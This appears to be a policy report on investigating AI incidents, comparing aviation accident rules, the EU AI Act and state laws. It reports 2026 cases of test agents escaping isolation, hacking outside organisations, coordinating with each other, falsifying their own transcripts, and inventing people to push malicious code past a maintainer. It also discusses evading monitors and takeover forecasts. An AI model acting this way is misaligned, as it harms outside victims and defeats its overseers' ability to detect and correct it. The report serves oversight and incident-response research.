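The case against METR is weakest on money. METR relies mainly on donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it could have paid for the $400,000 of credits it used at OpenAI. Paying for its own computing would remove an easy objection, although METR would still need OpenAI's permission to use a model without safeguards.

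Personal ties are harder to dismiss. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic if it were held to the rules for accountants.

Anthropic's published criteria for evaluators bar them from holding equity in the company. A protocol could also require each investigator to declare close friendships, past relationships and recent job offers. It would then need a second organisation ready to take over if a conflict ruled out the first. Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio and Accenture, and the company is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which has itself been the victim of an incident.

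Public funding does not guarantee an investigator's independence either. METR's donors include the UK AI Security Institute, so METR would be an awkward choice to investigate the institute's own incident of July 2026.

Gyges's point about staff has some merit. METR lists fewer than 30 technical staff, excluding its leadership, and six METR employees are already working at Anthropic. It would struggle to investigate serious incidents at two other companies in the same month. More people would help only if they had the right skills. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly says in the EconoTimes report that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

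Gyges is also right that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove them. A contract can make it embarrassing or expensive for Anthropic to withdraw, but only a legal power could prevent it.

### Agreements between developers

A fault in one company's models may also exist in another's. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. This is probably the closest developers have come to agreeing in advance on how to investigate incidents together. It gives members a way to warn each other, but a joint investigation would also need common definitions, preserved records and permission to publish.

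The events of July suggest that members could warn each other sooner. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's public disclosure, about two months after OpenAI staff had first noticed unauthorised internet access. There is no public record of whether OpenAI warned the other members privately. An earlier warning might have led Anthropic to search sooner, and perhaps to discover that some of its supposedly offline tests were connected to the internet.

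A shared protocol could make the first exchange automatic. When one company confirms a trigger, it would send the others a short description of the behaviour and a definition for identifying cases. Each company would search its own transcripts, so none would have to give transcripts to a competitor. It would then report the number of cases found, the number of transcripts searched and the results of a test with hidden cases.

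Competition law is a manageable obstacle to this kind of exchange. It mainly restricts coordination between competitors on prices, output or commercial plans, and the exchange of information that would help them coordinate. Sharing a description of how an agent misbehaved carries little legal risk. Sharing release dates or training budgets carries more, and companies would need careful legal advice before agreeing to delay new models until an investigation ended.

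In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar question, stating that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies can also describe a planned arrangement, such as a dormant protocol, to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to object. An answer can take months, so asking is almost useless once an incident has begun.

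The law generally protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so lawyers will want a signed confidentiality agreement before their company shares anything valuable with a competitor. A standing agreement would meet that need, but companies will still hesitate to reveal how they train their models.

Using an intermediary avoids much of this. In the four-company pilot, METR wrote a private report for each participant, and the companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence. No company had to read another's private report. An intermediary could likewise investigate an incident at several developers and publish the combined results. Combining the results would give a company little protection if nearly all the cases came from it, so the agreement should specify whether the intermediary may name that company.

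### Rules for academics

An academic can join an investigation most quickly through an organisation that already has an agreement. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research took part in the OpenAI investigation as a contractor for METR, so OpenAI did not have to negotiate with a separate institution. A university researcher could do the same if the university accepted the terms.

The hardest terms to agree on would probably be those covering publication. Many universities refuse contracts that give a company a veto over research, though they commonly accept a short delay while the company checks for confidential information. Anthropic's October terms might satisfy them, but the right OpenAI had to remove any non-public information probably would not.

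Some studies would not require academics to see the transcripts. In OpenSAFELY, a system set up in Britain in 2020 for research on health records, researchers write their analysis using dummy data. The system then runs it on the real records in a secure environment, and staff check the results before releasing them. A developer could similarly run an academic's classifier on its transcripts and return only the counts. The academic would need realistic dummy transcripts and a way to check for errors, such as a small masked sample.

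Public release is simpler where it is safe, as it was for the Mythos 5 transcript. But Anthropic chose which transcript to publish. For an incident involving hundreds of agents, a protocol could instead have outside investigators pick a random sample of transcripts to release. Before release, staff would remove personal data and details that would help someone repeat the attack.

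## Who would start an investigation, and on what authority?

METR could investigate OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 only because both companies agreed. Airlines and manufacturers can't refuse an investigation after a plane crash, because governments decided long ago who investigates and who has to hand over evidence.

### The aviation treaty

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating aircraft accidents. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, explains them in *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. An accident has occurred if someone on a flight dies or is seriously hurt, if the aircraft suffers damage that needs repair, or if it goes missing. The rules apply without anyone first deciding what caused the event or whether anyone was at fault. The country where the accident happened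 must then open an investigation, although it can pass some or all of the work to another country or a regional body. ICAO normally does not take part unless a country asks for its help.

Four other countries have a right to take part: the one that registered the aircraft, and the home countries of its operator, designer and manufacturer. According to guidance from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025), each can send an accredited representative, usually a professional investigator. Representatives may examine the wreckage, see all the relevant evidence, suggest questions for witnesses and join the discussions about causes. They can also bring advisers from the manufacturer or the airline. In return, they must share what they know with the lead country and disclose nothing without its consent. They can comment on the draft report and ask for their comments to appear with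 the final version.

A country whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries has a smaller role. Its expert can visit the site and pass on public information to the families, but does not see drafts or sensitive evidence.

The lead country should produce a preliminary report within 30 days, which it may keep confidential, and a final report within 12 months if possible. The Hugging Face attack ended on 13 July, so a preliminary report would have been due on 12 August, the day OpenAI told METR that its transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. An early report on an AI incident should therefore stick to established facts and list the missing evidence.

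Choosing the lead country would also be harder. A crash usually has one location, but the Hugging Face attack involved several companies' systems. A treaty could give the lead to the developer's home country and let the victims' countries send accredited representatives. But a few countries would then investigate most serious incidents, and each would have economic and military reasons to protect the companies it was investigating.

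The sole purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. American law supports this by keeping the investigators' final report out of damages trials, according to Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*. People suing an airline can still obtain the factual material and use it to argue that the accident had a different cause. No similar law protects the conclusions of investigators of AI incidents.

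### Bringing the manufacturer in

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) handles about 2,500 accidents and incidents a year with about 400 employees, partly by borrowing experts from the companies involved. NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the terms. The board can make a company a "party" to an investigation if the company has expertise it needs. The board has complete discretion over who becomes a party, except that the Federal Aviation Administration is automatically one. A company may send technical specialists, who report to the NTSB, but not lawyers.

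The parties help establish the facts and check the factual reports, which the board then makes public. They take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. They can propose their own findings, but those also become public.

This arrangement would suit AI incidents because nobody understands a model's training and test systems as well as its developer. METR's work at OpenAI was similar, except that OpenAI helped choose the questions and could redact the report.

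The party system's well-known weakness, as Salon (1999) described it, is that the NTSB depends on potential defendants for key information. Critics thought the board did too little to make them disclose evidence against themselves. Defenders replied that every party has a conflict of interest, so the findings end up balanced. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), a RAND study commissioned by the board's chairman, found that the system worked well under most circumstances, but that conflicts of interest could damage an investigation or people's trust in it. The Congressional Research Service (2006) still reported concerns, including about companies that lobbied officials over the wording of findings. Some experts wanted the NTSB to rely more on government laboratories and universities.

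The defenders' argument is weaker for AI. After a crash, the airline, the aircraft maker and the engine maker may each hope to show that someone else was at fault, so each has a reason to check the others' claims. In July, Hugging Face could have checked claims about the attack against its own records. But no other party could have checked what OpenAI said about its training.

The system also needs a way to deal with a party that breaks the rules. In June 2024, a Boeing executive gave journalists non-public information about a panel that had blown out of a 737 Max 9 in flight, and suggested possible causes. According to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), Boeing remained a party but lost access to the information that investigators were collecting, and could not question other participants at the hearing. The NTSB could risk losing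 Boeing's cooperation because it can subpoena documents and witnesses. If a developer broke its agreement with METR, METR could complain publicly but could not order the developer to hand over transcripts.

### What developers already have to report

Three laws and one voluntary accord now cover serious AI incidents or the companies that might cause them.

| Rules | What a developer must report | How soon | Who can investigate |
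|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Deaths and other serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure and, under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission, which can demand information and access to the model |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The attorney general can seek penalties, but the law creates no right to examine a model |
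| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator oversees developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No legal duty to report | Outside auditors in place by 31 December 2026 | The auditors, on terms that each company agrees with them |

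The European Union's *AI Act* requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The two-day period begins when the company becomes aware of the event, and the company need only reasonably suspect that its model was responsible, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

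The company files further reports every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the contents, including the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root-cause analysis. This schedule resembles the aviation timetable, except that the company under suspicion writes every report.

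Sidhu and colleagues set out the four parts of California's definition. Three require actual harm: harm from a catastrophic risk, theft or alteration of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer. A company's report can be very short, but it must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it plainly and state whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports.

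SB 53 may be more useful as a way to enforce a dormant protocol. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company wrote a dormant protocol into its framework, the state could penalize it for not following the protocol. The company could still amend the framework, but it would have to publish and justify the change.

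The White House accord is the least specific of the four. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors who already have access and security clearance could start an investigation quickly if their contracts allow it.

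#### Would these rules have covered the 2026 incidents?

It is not clear that SB 53 would apply to the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody died or was injured, so only the law's clause on deception could apply. OpenAI's agents did falsify parts of their own transcripts. The clause excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exclusion might not apply. The clause also requires evidence that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, which a company's lawyers could dispute at length.

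The European code is a better fit because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches without requiring an injury. Even so, a dormant protocol should have its own, simpler trigger. If researchers have to wait for lawyers to agree that an event meets a statutory definition, much of the evidence may be gone by the time they start.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has the strongest investigative powers over AI of any body described here, but they only took effect on 2 August 2026, after both companies had disclosed their incidents. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as the Commission's first choice. If those fail, it can request information, examine a model, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of global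 turnover. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel formally alerts it to systemic risks.

The details are in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August. They would solve several of the problems METR had at OpenAI:

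- Access can include the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, and can go beyond what the company's own employees have.
- The Commission can set a deadline and a minimum processing speed. METR had to ask OpenAI to raise its limits.
- The company may have to turn off any logging that would show it what the Commission is examining.
- A company that wants information kept secret can be made to justify each claim and describe each redaction. If it doesn't, the Commission may treat the document as containing no secrets.

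The Commission can also keep a standing list of independent experts and appoint them without a new selection process, which is close to what a dormant protocol needs. When checking an expert's independence, the Commission has to consider any contract the expert had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR has the most experience of such investigations, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic would not automatically exclude it, but they might make it among the hardest organisations to appoint.

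#### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

By 6 December 2026, the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. It was in talks with both companies by 31 July, Reuters reported (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 1 September it announced requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes these requests as a preliminary step.

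In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation over the hacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

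The Commission was still assessing the replies in December. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. The Commission also wanted to know whether the hacks had affected any EU-based organisations.

The main legal dispute is over the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both companies' incidents. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested instead treating the incidents as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

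The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach the real world, but neither company meant them to, and the Act's definition seems written for deliberate trials. OpenAI's case is more complicated because GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, ran about 5% of the agents. If that model was already on the market in July, OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for that part of the attack. Only a court can settle these questions, and that could take years.

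Staffing may also limit investigations. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They have to supervise every major developer, not just investigate two of them.

The Commission's role also differs from that of an aviation investigator. It looks for breaches of the law and can punish them, so the companies have a strong incentive to answer its questions narrowly. Because its aim is to decide whether a company complied, and it has to protect trade secrets, it could reach a sound decision while publishing little that would help other researchers understand why the agents behaved as they did.

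### Proposals for a dedicated investigator

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes giving an American government agency powers similar to those of nuclear and aviation regulators. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose a serious threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident. For example, the developer might have claimed that its model could not help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure. If the developer then found someone using the model to learn how to attack an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if the attack never took place.

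The developer would have 24 hours to notify the agency, which would coordinate any emergency response. The agency could then investigate the cause, with broad freedom to query the model, some access to its internal workings, and access to the developer's documents. It could order every relevant developer to fix the weakness, including those that had not had an incident.

An advantage of this definition is that the decision to investigate rests on comparing an event with a written claim. However, it also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each document before release to make sure it includes broad claims. A more serious limitation is that the proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would exclude most of the 2026 incidents, which arose in tests. Ortega accepts that companies could write similar documents for internal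 use.

The nuclear industry provides a better trigger for those cases. In 2024 an American nuclear operator had to notify the regulator because a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours. The event was reportable only because a barrier had failed, and there was no sign of a meltdown. An equivalent rule for AI would require a report whenever a supposedly isolated test turned out to have internet access, whatever the agents did with it. OpenAI would have had to report in late May, and Anthropic in January if it had noticed the access.

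The plan for the first 72 hours prioritizes preserving evidence and divides authority. The developer secures the records and writes a preliminary account that separates observations from interpretations, but it cannot certify that account as final. An independent evaluator tests the explanations and can recommend safeguards. Public officials decide whether to suspend the model or warn other companies, because technical experts have no mandate to impose the burdens those decisions involve. By the third day, the public should know who is investigating and when to expect the next update.

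The division is sensible, and it would have let someone other than Anthropic question Anthropic's July interpretation. But the plan assumes that the evaluator already has access and some official already has the power to act, and three days is not enough time to arrange either.

Developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and pay little attention to how different organisations would work together after one. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes preparing for this with a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.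 A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its plan required it to.

A dormant protocol could go into such a registry with very little change. The dated filing would show that the researchers had chosen their questions in advance, and the review might reveal that two teams were relying on the same evaluator. Mengesha says companies might resist because they would bear most of the burden while everyone shared the benefit, and because a published trigger would limit their freedom to decide later. The registry would have no power to open an investigation, but Mengesha thinks openness about plans may improve coordination substantially even without legal commitments.

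### Who decides that the trigger has been met?

The most detailed test for this decision concerns when to involve other countries. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, arrange eight criteria in order, which amount to these questions:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it within scope? Military use, for example, is not.
3. Does it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or loss of the developer's control? If so, escalate immediately.
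4. Is it part of a pattern that should be assessed as a whole?
5. How severe is the harm, on a five-level scale?
6. Do countries need to work together to contain it?
7. Will irreversible harm reach beyond the country affected?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a risk that other developers or countries have not dealt with?

The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified at the third question, before anyone had measured the harm. But someone at OpenAI would have had to recognise it as a loss of control, and in June the staff on call had seen no need to stop a run with similar activity. Gomez and Machado acknowledge that loss of control is among the least well-defined categories, and suggest choosing measurable substitutes before an incident. For example, an engineer on call could check whether an agent had contacted a system outside its permitted list.

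They also compared their criteria with the EU AI Act and SB 53, and found three features in these laws that could cause companies to miss incidents. Some rules require confirmed harm, but the developer that first notices a theft of model weights may never see what the thief does with them. Others apply to one event at a time, so they miss harm that builds up over many events. Some use legal tests that are almost impossible to apply under pressure, such as whether an event infringes fundamental rights under EU law.

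A single person should not be able to block a protocol's activation. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The people who notice a problem may be junior engineers, customers or the victims. In the EU, the Scientific Panel can bypass a company's management by sending an alert without waiting for the company to report. The panel has 60 independent members, mostly academics, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. It held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, almost three months after the attack on Hugging Face. To serve as an emergency trigger, the panel would need to keep a few members on call.

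Who can activate a protocol could also depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. Any employee on duty could order that records be preserved, since a false alarm would use little more than some storage. An outside investigator named in advance would then have a day or two to review the evidence and decide whether to start the full study. If the company disagreed, it could publish its reasons, but the study would go ahead. Deciding whether to start a study after a measured capability jump would take less judgment, because the protocol would already set the threshold.

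### Voluntary, contractual or statutory activation

| | Voluntary | Contractual | Statutory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The company, after the incident | Whoever the contract names | A regulator or public investigator |
| Speed | Nine days from OpenAI's discovery to its agreement with METR | Potentially the same day | Within hours in aviation, but the Commission was still assessing replies after more than four months |
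| Access | Whatever the company offers | Whatever the company accepted before it knew the facts | Potentially everything, including weights, though lawyers dispute whether this covers tests before release |
| Independence | The company can limit the questions and end the work | Stronger, until the contract expires or the company cancels it | The company cannot end it, but governments have interests of their own |

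Public investigations can start quickly. The NTSB can send a team within hours because it keeps one on call and nobody disputes its right to be there. The Commission started slowly, but its powers were only days old when METR was already working through OpenAI's transcripts, and it prefers to begin with discussions. A contract could probably make AI investigations similarly fast sooner than a new agency could, although no developer has yet tested such a contract with a real incident.

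Legal powers and signed agreements could work together. A law could require each major developer to have a signed agreement with an approved investigator and to activate it when a stated trigger occurs. The regulator would choose the investigator from a list, so that companies could not pick the most lenient one, and would use its own powers if a company refused.

A national law would still leave gaps. It cannot cover a foreign developer that doesn't sell its models in that country, and governments might exempt work for their own armed forces. Voluntary investigations would remain the only option in some of these cases.

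### Would companies record and share less?

The usual objection to stronger powers is that they make it legally riskier for companies to keep full records and report quickly. The problem is worst in the EU, where the body that receives the report can also impose the fine. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's statement that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That is some reassurance, but it is not a promise to ignore the facts in the report. Deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident also give it a reason not to look hard for incidents.

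This effect is hard to measure, because a log a company chose not to keep leaves no trace. The events of 2026 are slight evidence against it. OpenAI and Anthropic first disclosed their incidents days before the Commission gained its powers, but both published much fuller accounts afterwards, when fines were possible. They may have thought that the research exemption protected them, or that silence would look worse.

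Aviation has separate rules for recording and reporting. Airliners must carry flight recorders, so an airline cannot reduce its legal risk by recording less. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme. The aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person involved files a report within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

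AI regulators could require developers to keep basic logs of every agent under test. They could also waive fines for a near miss, such as a test with an unintended internet connection, but only if the developer reported it within a fixed number of days and still had the logs.

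## Are AI incidents predictable enough for templates?

Even an investigator with legal powers and complete logs has to decide what to ask. A dormant protocol can supply the questions only if the next incident resembles earlier ones. People drafting one might try to predict that some incident will happen, what type it will be (for example, an agent under test attacking an outside company), and its details, including the model, the company and the agent's reasons.

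A template is worth writing only if some incident is likely. The type of incident matters because it determines which questions, searches and experiments to prepare. The details can be left blank, and some can even turn out to be wrong, as they did in Britain's influenza studies when COVID-19 arrived. The same types of incident recurred often enough in 2026 to make templates worthwhile, but a list of types can go out of date within months.

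### The kinds that recur

The best record of incident types before the summer is *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases that METR compiled for its Frontier Risk Report in May. According to The Decoder, a few types recur: agents escaped from test environments, gained permissions they were not meant to have, made up results and tried to hide what they had done.

METR grades each case on two scales, overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid discovery). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to stop or catch the agent. Twenty-five of the cases involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent's deception could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

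The catalogue shows which kinds of incident exist, but not how common they are. Eighteen cases came from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models. That share probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously.

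METR found that no agent in the catalogue had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The 44 cases were not a random sample, and even if they had been, finding none would be compatible with a rate of up to 6.6%. Less than two months later, OpenAI's agents were falsifying entries in their own transcripts. METR did not see them erase earlier entries, so its May finding still narrowly holds. But anyone writing a template from the catalogue would probably have assumed that transcripts were reliable.

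Anthropic's incidents are stronger evidence that incidents follow patterns. Anthropic considers them more severe than anything in its earlier model reports, but not a new kind of misalignment. It had already seen Claude Fable 5 describe price-fixing as unethical and then make excuses for doing it in a simulated business, and it had seen Claude Mythos Preview search for users' credentials. Someone could have used those reports to list biased reasoning and recklessness as types of incident, but the reports gave no sign that a security exercise would be accidentally connected to the internet.

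### Six reports from four tests

On 5 August, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) counted at least four such cases in a month. Two more reports followed within days. Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, The Star, 2026). A letter to Meta from US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates the disclosure to 5 August and identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1.

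The other report, on the Chinese company Moonshot's model Kimi K3, came from Frontier Security, the firm testing the model, rather than from Moonshot. The Next Web (2026) describes a milder case, in which the model got online and downloaded the answers to its test but attacked nobody.

| Report | Whose agents | How they reached the internet | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI's | They got past the controls meant to isolate them | Attacked Hugging Face |
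| Anthropic, 30 July and September | Anthropic's | A testing partner had left access open by mistake | Broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents |
| AISI, 4 August | Anthropic's and OpenAI's | AISI had allowed it | Tried to plant malicious code and deceive the person reviewing it |
| OpenAI, 4 August | OpenAI's | The same partner had left access open by mistake | Broke into a real website |
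| Meta, 5 August | Meta's | The same partner had left access open by mistake | Exploited a weakness in another company's service |
| Frontier Security, 6 August | Moonshot's | Frontier had left access open by mistake | Downloaded the answers |

The six reports are less independent than they look, because they come from only four test set-ups. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) points out that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all got out during tests with the same company, Irregular. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case involved exactly the same problem as Anthropic's. OpenAI (2026) explains in its statement of 4 August that the fictional target in its test happened to have the same name as a real web address. One of Anthropic's incidents began the same way, so the two companies may have used the same exercise, though neither says so.

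Nor did the incidents themselves all happen that summer, since the search that OpenAI's disclosure prompted at Anthropic turned up one from January.

The cases at Irregular are still useful evidence, because they come close to an experiment in which models from three companies ran in the same faulty set-up. Models from all three attacked real targets. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks similar behaviour across developers may be a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute gives more weight to the role of the people who designed the tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

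Both views support preparing a template for security tests. But all six reports concern such tests, so if Mitchell is right, there is less reason to expect the same template to fit an agent that manages customers' accounts.

Counting set-ups instead of reports also makes the next case look less predictable. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next case will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of cases. Here a kind is a way in which agents reached the internet, and two kinds occur once: defeating the isolation and having permission. The estimate is 2/6, or 33%, with six reports and 2/4, or 50%, with four set-ups. Four cases are far too few for a dependable figure, but whoever maintains a template could recalculate it as cases accumulate.

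### What happened in AISI's 122 runs

AISI's report is a better guide to frequency than the others because it covers every run of one exercise. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

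| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs, compared with 8% overall. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 is 10% to 36% if its runs were independent, but they were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind. OpenAI adds that its own agent reused a credential that the other developer's agent had left in public. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the true uncertainty is wider than that interval.

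In the most serious sequence, that agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

Some of the causes had also appeared in the Hugging Face attack. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. That mistake cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid manipulating people, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

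Anthropic found no coordination or concealment in its own four incidents, one of which involved Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 did both in AISI's test. A protocol based on the model's past record would therefore have omitted questions about coordination and concealment, two of the most important to ask. AISI warns that it saw few events, under very specific conditions, and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

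### What surprised the investigators

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff who investigated the Hugging Face attack, has described how wrong her initial picture was. She had assumed that a few agents had got out separately, or that one had created some helpers. She thought the agents wanted the answers to their tasks, and that reports of them leaving notes for each other might be a garbled account of something ordinary. She was surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to help others, and by how much effort they put into falsifying their transcripts.

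These surprises were mostly in the answers to the agreed questions about reasoning, collaboration and concealment, which had already given the investigators a reason to look for things they did not expect to find. The surprises also affected the methods, because a study designed for a handful of agents could not have worked for 1,200.

Even the questions might not fit a more serious incident. In Cotra's personal view, the attack was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected in late August that, within about six months, leading agents could probably keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. That forecast depends on capabilities continuing to improve very quickly, and others may reasonably disagree about how far the attack was from a takeover.

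Her point about the evidence holds even if the forecast is wrong. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. Agents that set out to deceive investigators might leave much less evidence, or leave records that point to the wrong cause.

The known cases are also only those that somebody noticed. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. When Anthropic first disclosed its incidents, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. Templates based on known cases will therefore fit careless agents better than careful ones.

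### Applying a 2025 framework to two incidents

One way to test whether AI incidents are predictable enough for templates is to apply a template from before the summer to incidents that happened later. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues published a framework for finding the causes of agent incidents. The table applies the framework's list of causes to the Hugging Face attack and to the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software.

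| Question the incident raised | Incident | In the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Was the agent working from false information? | Both | Yes |
| Did the instructions leave its limits unclear? | Mythos 5 | Yes |
| Did it have more access than anyone intended? | Both | Yes |
| Had training rewarded similar behaviour? | Both | Yes |
| Did it draw conclusions that the evidence did not support? | Both | Yes |
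| Was the task impossible? | Hugging Face | Partly: the list has time limits and conflicting instructions, but not a task without a permitted solution |
| Did the agent realise it was overstepping and carry on? | Both | Partly: choosing the wrong goal counts as an error, but deliberate disobedience has no entry |
| Had the same thing happened elsewhere? | Both | Partly: version numbers let investigators group reports, but there is no search for other cases |
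| Did agents work together? | Hugging Face | No |
| Had agents falsified the records? | Hugging Face | No |
| Why did nobody stop it sooner? | Both | No |
| Would the agents have gone further in other circumstances? | Both | No |

The framework covers five of the 12 questions, part of three more, and none of the remaining four. It would have given investigators a reasonable start on both incidents, but they could easily have missed what made the Hugging Face attack unusual.

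The framework could have included a question about collaboration. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on the risks of interacting agents, which one of them, Alan Chan, co-wrote. They knew about the general risk but built the framework around one agent at a time. The framework also omits supervision, which is odd because the aviation scheme they modelled it on has a whole level for it. Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for someone to have stepped in.

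The list might also have misled investigators in the Mythos 5 case. Its closest entries, misinterpreting information and relying on incorrect assumptions, match the explanation Anthropic gave in July and later withdrew. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision.

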